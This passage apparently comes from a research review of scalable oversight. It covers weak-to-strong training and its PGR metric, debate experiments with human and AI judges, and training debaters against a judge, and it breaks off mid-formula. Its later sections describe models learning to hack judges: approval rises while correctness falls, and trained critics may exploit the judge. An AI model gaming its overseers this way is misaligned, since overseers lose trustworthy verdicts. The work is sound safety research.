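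The team also tried one method at production scale, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset on the helpfulness of chat answers. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. It uses several prompts to have the student pick the better answer, estimates from the replies where the teacher tends to go wrong, and corrects the labels. In production, the base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect this was because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. One trial of one method with a known weak point doesn't show whether the 0.97 on a 4-billion-parameter model would carry over to the models that companies deploy.

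### What PGR hides

All of this relies on PGR, which behaves badly when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling. Take a teacher with 70.00% accuracy, a ceiling of 70.08% and a student at 71.23%. The student has gained 1.23 points and the gap is 0.08 points, so

PGR = (71.23 − 70.00) / (70.08 − 70.00) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

or 1,537.5%. If the same student had faced a ceiling of 80%, its PGR would have been about 12%. And if the ceiling model had scored 69.92%, a difference that an unlucky random seed could easily cause, PGR would have been minus 1,537.5%.

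The accuracies above are invented, but the PGR is real. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% for a student trained with a confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons between safer and less safe answers. The teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%. Across three training runs, these scores had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.8 points, several times the 0.08-point gap between teacher and ceiling.

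*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses PGR to evaluate probes, ran into the same problem and recommends averaging the accuracies before dividing. The results of Le and colleagues show the difference this makes. They trained reward models on six preference datasets, using a pair of Meta's Llama models (a teacher with about 1 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion) and a pair of Qwen models (1.7 and 8 billion). The table gives the gap between teacher and ceiling, and the PGR of naive training, when the training and test examples come from the same dataset.

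| Dataset | Llama gap (points) | Llama PGR | Qwen gap (points) | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 32% | 3.49 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | 99% | 0.26 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 73% | 0.46 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | 123% | 0.92 | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 146% | 0.08 | 1,025% |
| RAIL | 1.85 | 56% | 2.67 | −19% |
| All six, averaged before dividing | 3.10 | 84% | 1.31 | −16% |

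The plain average of the twelve percentages is 141%, which would mean that weak labels are much better than correct ones. Averaging the scores before dividing gives 54%. The model families differed widely, with the Llama student recovering 84% of its gap and the Qwen student ending slightly below its teacher. So low recovery on reward modelling isn't universal, even with the naive method, and it isn't confined to OpenAI's data. But these numbers deserve little weight because the gaps are so small. Only one of the twelve cases has a gap above five points, and naive training recovered 32% of it.

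A high PGR can also reflect knowledge that the student already had rather than anything it learned from weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used small teachers to train larger students on general knowledge, maths and chess. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, their teacher averaged 52.6%, a student more than twenty times its size averaged 79.4% before any further training, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 87.0%. By the usual formula, the student's PGR before it had seen any weak labels was (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78.

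Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore start their scale at the untrained student, so their recovery figures are not comparable with PGR. On that stricter scale, naive training of this student recovered 87% of the possible improvement. They added a small network that estimates from the teacher's activations whether each label is right, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. Recovery rose to 101%. Across eight teacher-student pairings on such questions, filtered weak labels did about as well as correct labels in five and significantly better in one.

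The filter has to learn from some correct labels, although they may come from a different set of questions. It worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The experiments did not include preferences. The results make a general failure of weak-to-strong training unlikely, but they do not reduce the doubt about reward modelling.

### Transfer between preference datasets

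A reward model trained on one set of comparisons will score answers from many other sources. Le and colleagues tested how well students handle this change. For example, they trained teacher and student on one dataset about helpfulness, then tested the student on others that differed in their prompts, the style of their answers and how people or models had rated them. Good recovery on the original dataset predicted results on the others poorly. The student with the PGR of 1,537.5% did slightly worse than its teacher on another dataset about harmlessness.

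Most of the loss in such results comes from moving to an unfamiliar dataset, though it can look like a failure of weak labels. On unfamiliar datasets, naively trained students were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a strong model trained on correct labels from the dataset being tested. To split that shortfall, the researchers added a third model, trained on correct labels from the student's original dataset. It fell 5.22 points short, so weak labels accounted for only the remaining 1.15 points.

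Reward models that never had a weak teacher show a similar weakness. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 leading reward models on 1,097 cases in which different users want different things from an answer. The best model picked the right candidate 49.27% of the time. This counts against blaming weak-to-strong training for poor transfer, since replacing every weak label with a correct one would leave most of the problem in place. PGR can't reveal this because it compares the student with a ceiling that has the same weakness.

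The part of the loss that weak labels do cause seems fixable. Le and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the student's activations from drifting far from those of an untouched copy of the same model. This reduced the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23 and increased training time by about 14%. When used to choose the best of four answers, the improved reward models were right about two percentage points more often than naively trained ones. Even with the penalty, one Qwen student scored 2.6 points below its teacher on one of the unfamiliar datasets.

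Weak supervision is harder when the teacher is also working with unfamiliar material. In the payroll example, the manager might mark programs in a language she has never seen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images, using a teacher that learned from clear photographs and then labelled corrupted ones for the student. The student finished worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. The paper's remedy is to use several teachers and let the student learn, during training, how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. The paper also applied this method to preferences, using teachers that had learned from comparisons about helpfulness to label comparisons about harmlessness, and reports a 33% improvement over the best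 alternative. Unlike the other studies here, it also used the weak preferences to train a model that writes answers, and judged the model by those answers.

### Two ways in which the experiments are too easy

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two ways their experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model. Both make weak-to-strong training look better than it would be with such a model.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between its experiments and the future case imitation saliency. Today's students have had little training in predicting small language models, so they don't easily copy the teacher. In the experiments, larger students were less likely than smaller ones to repeat the teacher's errors. A future model trained on a great deal of human writing will probably be very good at predicting people. The easiest way for it to fit the manager's labels may then be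 to work out which program she would approve, in which case copying would be a bigger danger than the experiments suggest.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The student's pretraining text contains human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, so elicitation may be easy because the student has already seen people do the task well. Nobody has written down superhuman judgements for a superhuman model to read, so it may hold such knowledge in a form that is harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation. When they used an old image classifier to teach a newer vision model pretrained on unlabelled images, the student still did much better than its teacher.

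Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much the student's pretraining contributes. They took 154 pretraining snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, and from each snapshot they trained a reward model on weak labels. Students from the earliest snapshots failed to beat their teachers. Recovery improved as pretraining went on, then levelled off. In one setting, the accuracy of a linear probe on a snapshot explained about 90% of the variation in how well weak-to-strong training worked. Across the whole study, probe accuracy predicted this better than the usual measure of pretraining progress.

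Here interpretability could fail for the same reason as weak-to-strong training. If a student does badly because it doesn't yet represent the concept in a usable form, a probe on the same student will do badly too. The levelling-off suggests that more pretraining may not fix the problem by itself. Yao and colleagues attribute it to errors in the weak labels.

Both differences make the method look better than it is, so low recovery in the laboratory is more worrying than it appears, and high recovery is less reassuring. A laboratory should therefore need less evidence to believe a low score from a well-run experiment than to believe a score of 0.97. This applies only to the two differences that Burns and colleagues name. If raters' habits account for some of the low recovery on preferences, however, they make the method look worse than it is.

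### A criterion for persistent low recovery

The thresholds below are a proposal for a test that a laboratory could fix in advance. Their exact values are arbitrary, but each answers a weakness in the evidence so far. Recovery on reward modelling would be persistently low if all four of these conditions held:

1. **Gap size.** The ceiling beats the teacher by at least five points of accuracy on every dataset used, and by several times the variation between training runs. The researchers average accuracies before dividing, and they also report the score of the untrained student. Only one of the twelve cases in the table above would qualify.
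2. **Methods tried.** The best of several serious methods still has a PGR below 0.25. They include a confidence loss, a filter for unreliable labels, a method that uses the student's activations, and an automated search at least as large as the one in 2026. The researchers score the chosen method once, on examples that the search never touched. At $18,000 a search, and with Anthropic already using the same approach on other alignment failures such as deception, few laboratories could plead expense.
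3. **Transfer.** The result holds on at least three preference datasets with different raters. On unfamiliar data, the student also falls well short of a strong model trained on correct labels from the same source, so that the weak labels are to blame and not the general fragility of reward models. At least one dataset has labels from experts who could check the answers, to keep raters' habits from passing for truth.
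4. **Scale.** Recovery does not improve over three or more sizes or generations of student, including one model of the size that companies deploy, while the teacher stays the same.

The evidence up to late 2026 does not meet this standard. The 2023 study comes closest on scale, since recovery stayed poor over a very wide range of models, but it tried few methods and used a single private dataset. It is fairly well established that naive training and a week of hand-tuning have given low recovery on preferences in more than one laboratory. The second condition fails on small models because one method recovered 0.97 of the gap, unless that method collapses on fresh preference data. Nobody has properly tested the condition on large models, because the Sonnet 4 trial used one method and measured a gain in points without a gap to compare it with. The most informative next experiment would be to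 run the methods that recovered 0.97 and 0.93 on a current production model, with a teacher at least five points below the ceiling, and to score each once. If both recovered less than 0.25 there, the case for moving people away from weak-to-strong training would be much stronger than it is on the evidence published so far.

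## Whether debate helps a judge find the truth or favours persuasive falsehoods

Debate could do more damage than weak-to-strong training, which at worst leaves a strong model repeating its teacher's mistakes. In a debate, a clever argument might persuade a judge to choose the wrong answer when she would have been right on her own. If that happened often, a laboratory would have good reason to stop using debate to assess answers. But most of the disappointing experiments have found only that judges did about as well without debates as with them.

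### Three outcomes

Experimenters can test debate on questions that each have one true and one false answer. The same model argues for both answers, and the judge sees each debate in both speaking orders, so neither side gains from ability or position. Debate has a truth advantage, for that judge and those questions, when *w*, the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer, is greater than 0.5. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a more general measure of how strongly any oversight method favours telling the truth over deceiving.

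Debate helps a judge if she answers the same questions more accurately with it than without it, adds nothing if her accuracy is the same, and misleads her if her accuracy is lower. For example, if her accuracy falls from 85% without debate to 79% with it, debate has misled her, even though the true answer still wins about four debates in five.

Only the third outcome can mean that debate favours persuasive falsehoods, but it can also have a duller cause. Let *c* be the share of initially wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and *m* the share of initially right judges whom it talks into the wrong answer. Then

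*w* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose judges answer 85% of questions correctly before a debate (*a* = 0.85), and debates merely confuse them, so that they correct 20% of their wrong answers (*c* = 0.2) and abandon 20% of their right ones (*m* = 0.2). Their accuracy drops to 0.68 + 0.03, or 71%, even though false arguments were no more persuasive than true ones, because the judges had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Such confusion pulls accuracy towards 50%, the score a judge would get by tossing a coin. False arguments are more persuasive than true ones only if *m* is greater than *c*.

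### The record up to 2024

After the short debates of 2022 failed and the longer ones of 2023 succeeded, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested the same kind of question, about a long text, with language models as debaters. Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters, but made them more persuasive by other means, such as generating several versions of a speech and keeping the best. People and weaker models who could not see the text judged more accurately after reading these debates, and their accuracy rose further when the debaters were more persuasive. So extra skill on both sides seems to have helped the side with the true answer more.

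Later that year, Kenton and colleagues added maths, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but gave mixed results when they did not. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly summarises the finding as showing that, without hidden evidence, debate did not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly.

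Experiments that hide the evidence from the judge make debate look better than it is. A judge who cannot see the story starts at about 50% accuracy, so her score has a lot of room to rise, and confusion alone cannot lower it. The debaters can quote the story, and in many of these experiments software confirms that each quotation is genuine. An honest debater can then settle a question by finding the right sentence, while a dishonest one cannot invent a sentence in reply. Much of the judge's gain may come from having somebody look things up for her, whereas the manager lacks skill rather than access to the evidence.

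### People as judges

The judges in the 2023 study also began with no opinion about the stories, and Michael and colleagues warned that they had not tested people with strong existing views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested such people on claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Some of their judges accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% in the first group and from 62.0% to 69.0% in the second, and it did better than consultancy in both. The sceptics gained about as much as the other group, which counts against the fear that debate merely lets people find arguments for what they already think.

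In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a larger set of experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one defending the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, a judge might think that supersonic airliners had never existed, and so expect a claim about American policy towards them to be false.

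The researchers divided 507 people among five set-ups. In the basic debate set-up, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that debate helped these judges, but weaker evidence of a truth advantage. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed at random after reading the debate, the result would have been at least that far from an even split about one time in six. And because the group started below 50%, even a debate that only confused the judges would have raised its score. The results from two other groups are reassuring on this point. Both judged a debate alone before discussing it, one with other people and one with two AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from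 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. Neither rise was significant after correction for the number of tests, but both groups finished above 50%, which confusion cannot explain.

A fourth group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related statement. For example, someone convinced by a debate about airline policy that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about an accident involving one. This group got 58.4% right, close to the figure for people who answered about the statement they had just seen debated, though the margin of error is 49% to 67%.

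Supervisors could also make better use of the verdicts. When the researchers combined individual verdicts into small-group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. They calculated this from existing data, so it is not an independent replication. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing. Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Across two of the set-ups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which about 28% of them did. The manager might therefore rely on debate only when she ends up sure, and send the other cases to an expert.

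### Models as judges

Companies that train models on millions of answers will need AI to judge most of those answers. When Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to models weaker than the debater, the results were much less consistent.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes, up |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes, up |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
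| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, down |

Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by about six points, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while consultancy lowered it by nearly eight points, which passed the threshold. Gemma's accuracy fell by far too much to be explained by chance. It fell almost exactly to the level of random guessing, so the simplest explanation is that a small model lost track of the argument. The score does not suggest that Gemma found the false side more convincing. Debate is harmful either way for a laboratory that wants to use Gemma as a judge, but if the problem is confusion, the remedy is a better judge.

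Most of these models already knew the facts, presumably from their training data, which left debate little to add. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, to imitate a biased judge. With these instructions, debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's average changed little, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because judges with the true belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4% while judges with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Each group moved further towards the view it started with, despite seeing the same debates. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

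The clearest sign that wrong positions can be more persuasive comes from panels of judges who talked to each other after the debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 deliberated, a judge given the true belief but outnumbered by judges with the false one gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time. An outnumbered judge given the false belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. In the terms used above, *m* was greater than *c* for both panel sizes.

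This is weak evidence, though, because the arguments that swayed these judges came from other judges with planted beliefs, after the debaters had finished. The difference was not statistically significant once the judges' confidence was taken into account. It also reversed when the panel mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas. In panels of seven, judges with the true belief gave it up 11.1% of the time, and judges with the false belief did so 27.8% of the time. So a laboratory should avoid using copies of one model as a jury, but the result does not show that a debater can win more easily with a falsehood.

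### A critic who knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study from May 2026, tries to predict when debate will help an AI judge. It uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. The judge, a weaker model from the same company, is given the whole problem and the proposed answer with no evidence hidden, which is close to the manager's position.

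The study scores judges by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the answers that deserve the label receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that calls every answer correct is right 60% of the time, but its F1 for "incorrect" is zero, so its macro-F1 is below 0.4.

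Three of the five debater-judge pairs scored about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, though a simpler prompt cut one of these gains to 7. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful improvement if the verdicts will be used as rewards, because approving a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it.

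The pairs that gained met two conditions that the others did not. The critic, working alone, was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In every pair, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough. In the successful pairs, judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own in at least 91% of the debates examined. In one unsuccessful pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% when a critic was added. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairs, so it is unclear from this study which matters more.

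An update the following month makes the second condition look doubtful. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems and examined cases where the critic was wrong. In one of the successful pairs, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is to be expected, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky et al. conclude that judges were probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them, despite instructions to check for themselves. If so, debate worked because the critic was well informed and honest, and a critic with a reason to lie might have persuaded the judge just as easily.

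A commenter who had worked on earlier debate studies made the related objection that, because the critic is free to agree, the set-up is a grader with some extra structure and does not test debate between adversaries. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is collaborative. Their results are good evidence that a second opinion can help a weak judge, even one who sees everything. They are much weaker evidence about whether true answers have an advantage in debate, because nobody in the experiment had to argue for an answer known to be false. The experiments also found that replies after the critic's first message made no difference to the verdicts of successful pairs. If persuasion had been affecting the verdicts, those replies should have made them better or worse.

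### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debate is the wrong format for a weak judge. They gave two strong models very hard multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects, and kept 620 that only one model answered correctly. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the specific premise or step their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. Two weak models acted as judges.

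Averaged over all the conditions, a judge was right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after a collaborative discussion. One of the two answers in each debate was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate raised accuracy by narrowing many options to two, and the arguments themselves seem to have contributed nothing on average.

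Collaboration has a similar weakness. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on theirs. Always believing the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6% on these questions, slightly more than the collaborative method. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, which a manager cannot do if she worries that her AI system is hiding something.

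The worst result for debate in the recent literature came from their hardest questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection at the edge of expert knowledge. After debates on these questions, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was right 34.7% of the time with one pair of debaters and 32.6% with the other. When the same models wrote their arguments separately instead of replying to each other, the judge was right 58.0% and 51.2% of the time. The samples were only 88 and 80 questions, but luck alone would rarely put a judge so far below 50%, so debate does seem to have misled this one.

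Still, the debaters were two different models, and each argued only for the answer it had chosen, so the judge may have preferred one model's way of arguing. Always siding with the weaker debater would have scored 36.4% and 38.8%, close to the judge's actual scores. To tell whether the judge favoured false answers or one debater, the experimenters would have to make both models argue both sides. The judge may also sometimes have chosen an answer that neither debater defended, which would lower its score without any persuasion. Judge strength also mattered, since in one pair stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with collaboration.

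Other researchers have also suspected that the format is at fault. *Writeup*, a progress report on debate, found in early experiments on physics puzzles that dishonest debaters in free-form exchanges could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of their case, so its researchers turned to structured formats. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) return to free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, keep the argument but let each expert defend only an answer it believes. This did better than relying on a single expert on six tasks. As with the critic in the programming experiments, nobody is asked to lie, so the method cannot measure how well a lie would have done.

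### What the debaters believe

Debate's supporters expect it to favour the truth because they think lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater arguing for a false answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured what models believed before making them argue. The debates covered 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion on which four models gave stable answers, and a weaker model judged them. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed.

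That supports the theory, but only as far as the debaters' beliefs are true. If both debaters wrongly believe that the payroll program calculates overtime correctly, the one defending it has the advantage of arguing for what it believes. The same effect would favour the false answer on a question where capable models share a misconception.

The advantage may also have come from the judge. Across different debaters and both speaking orders, the judge chose the same position on a given dilemma 84.5% of the time on average, which Carro and colleagues attributed mostly to its prior views. Models trained on similar text tend to have similar opinions, so a debater arguing for its own belief was probably often arguing for the judge's too. When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing what each debater believed, it rated those written against the debater's beliefs as clearer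 and more relevant. The 2025 experiment also found a strong bias towards the second speaker in sequential debates. Experimenters who do not balance the speaking order could mistake that bias for an advantage for truth or for falsehood.

Most experiments use two copies of one model, partly to keep the debaters equally able, but this can limit what debate adds. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) analyses how much debate can add when the debaters know different things, and proves that debate between two models with identical training data offers nothing beyond a method that uses one model. The proof depends on a simplified description of what models know, and an opponent with the same knowledge may still have more reason to look for faults. But it gives one explanation of why so many experiments with matched debaters have found no effect.

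### The choice of baseline

Several of these conclusions depend on what debate is compared with. The usual baseline is a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is a reasonable model of a deceptive AI system, but a poor model of an ordinary one that is usually right and sometimes mistaken.

The June results let us compare debate with two baselines. In consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and argued for it. In the other baseline, the judge saw the answer without further argument. The scores are macro-F1.

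| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
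| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

In maths, debate does better than consultancy for all three pairs. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate helps one pair, makes no difference to another and lowers the third's score by five points. In the last two cases, the proposer's speeches made the judge too ready to agree. The critic fully offset this effect where debate made no difference, but only partly where the score fell. The large gains in logic, and in code for the stronger Qwen pair, hold in both comparisons.

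Debate's measured advantage also depends on the choice of score. The commenter on the June update objected that judges score higher on macro-F1 when they split their verdicts evenly, and that consultancy pushes judges towards approval, so debate could score higher without improving judgement. Elasky and colleagues responded by publishing ordinary accuracy. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on this measure, but it still led by about 11 points for both logic pairs, 7.6 for the stronger Qwen pair in code, and 2.5 and 5.0 for two of the maths pairs. The remaining three differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

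Even an unaided judge's score can be a misleading baseline. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier work that had seemed to show people benefiting from a simple oversight method. It suggests that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise gone along with the AI. If the AI is capable, a judge who does this will beat her own unaided score without checking a single argument. Experimenters should therefore also report the score she would get by following that rule, and the score she would get by always trusting the stronger model. For example, the collaborative method of Jiang and colleagues beats the unaided judge by more than 40 points but does not beat always trusting the stronger model.

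### What would show that debate misleads

A laboratory could conclude that debate favours persuasive falsehoods only if accuracy fell in a way that confusion cannot explain. Suppose 400 people judge claims about computer code, with the code in front of them, and 240 are right before the debates. Afterwards, 30% of those 240 switch to the wrong answer, while only 10% of the other 160 switch to the right one, so accuracy drops from 60% to 46%. If 30% of both groups had switched, accuracy would have dropped to 54%. That would still be a reason not to use these debates, but the judges would have been equally open to true and false arguments. These numbers are invented, but any experiment that records verdicts before and after a debate can measure the real ones.

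The pattern would have to appear with suitable judges. People with some relevant skill matter most, since they stand in for the manager or for the engineer who reviews her software. A laboratory should also test AI judges of several sizes from each of at least three families, including some from a different family than the debaters. If only the smallest models go wrong, as Gemma did, the laboratory needs a stronger judge. If accuracy keeps falling as judges improve, debate itself is probably at fault. Engels and colleagues found the opposite in their debate game.

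The tasks should cover at least three subjects, with nothing hidden from the judge, and the debaters should be clearly better than the judge at answering the questions alone. The judge's unaided accuracy should be between 55% and 80%, so that debate can either raise or lower it. The same model should argue both sides, in both speaking orders. Under those conditions, debate would count as misleading if it lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points in every subject, for people and for most of the AI judges, and if judges abandoned right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones.

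No published result on this question comes close to justifying a move of effort away from debate. In both of the recent studies that measured people's beliefs before the debate, people became more accurate. The debates on Humanity's Last Exam are the most worrying evidence. Repeating them with people as judges and the debaters' sides swapped would be a cheap way to find out whether the worry is justified.

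A null result is much weaker evidence against debate than the misleading pattern, because it has many possible causes. The judge may already know the answers, or the debaters may know no more than she does. The experiment may also be too small. Researchers comparing two separate groups need about 1,600 judgements in each to reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%. Suppose a workable form of debate gives a null result half the time, and a hopeless one 70% of the time. One null result would then lower the probability that debate can work from 50% to 42%. If the misleading pattern turned up 2% of the time with a workable method and 30% of the time with a hopeless one, seeing it would lower the probability from 50% to 6%.

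When debate adds nothing, the laboratory spends more to get the same verdicts, whereas misleading debates make its verdicts worse. The laboratory can often predict when debate will add nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends having the critic and the judge each label the same set of answers alone before any debates take place. If the critic does no better than the judge, the laboratory should expect the debates to add nothing, and should find a better critic before it gives up on debate.

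## What happens when models are trained to win debates

The AI debaters in these experiments did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test because it rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge often accepts one kind of bad argument, and an untrained debater happens to use it in one debate out of a hundred. Each time it works, training makes the debater slightly more likely to use it again, until it appears in most debates. So even if debate favors true answers with untrained debaters, it can stop favoring them during training.

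Models trained without an opponent quickly learn to hack the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems, with another model's verdict as the only reward. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, no model gained more than four points of accuracy on new problems, but the judge's approval rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained about five points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their verdicts.

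Debate adds a critic, which should expose bad answers that the judge would otherwise accept. But the critic is also trained on the judge's verdicts, so it may learn to exploit the judge too.

### One step of training

Earlier work, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned each debater one of two answers and looked at whether the judge became more accurate. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the model's own answers improve. They care about this because they would keep only the model's first answer once it is in use, and discard the critic. Their model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged throughout. The tasks were competition maths problems. One step of training goes as follows:

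1. The model reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, now with the critic's instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, and a longer critique costs the critic part of its reward.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
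4. The share of verdicts in favour of the answer becomes the generator's reward, and the critic receives the remainder.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on the rewards from both roles.

The researchers vary one turn at a time to see which text earned the reward. For example, they might hold a solution fixed, sample four critiques of it and find that these receive rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The model then becomes more likely to write critiques like the fourth. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the solution was correct. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

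### Better answers and a steadier judge

At its peak, the model trained with a critic answered 74.7% of new problems correctly. Without a critic, the peak was 72.6%. A third model, trained on correct labels, reached 77.3%. With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Debate's PGR of 0.45 uses training without a critic as the baseline, rather than a weak teacher. If the baseline were the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, training without a critic would recover 56% of the gap and debate would recover 76%. The ceiling is also uncertain because it comes from a single run. If it were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate's PGR would rise from 0.45 to 0.66.

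The more useful result is that the judge stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge approves, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it approves. Then

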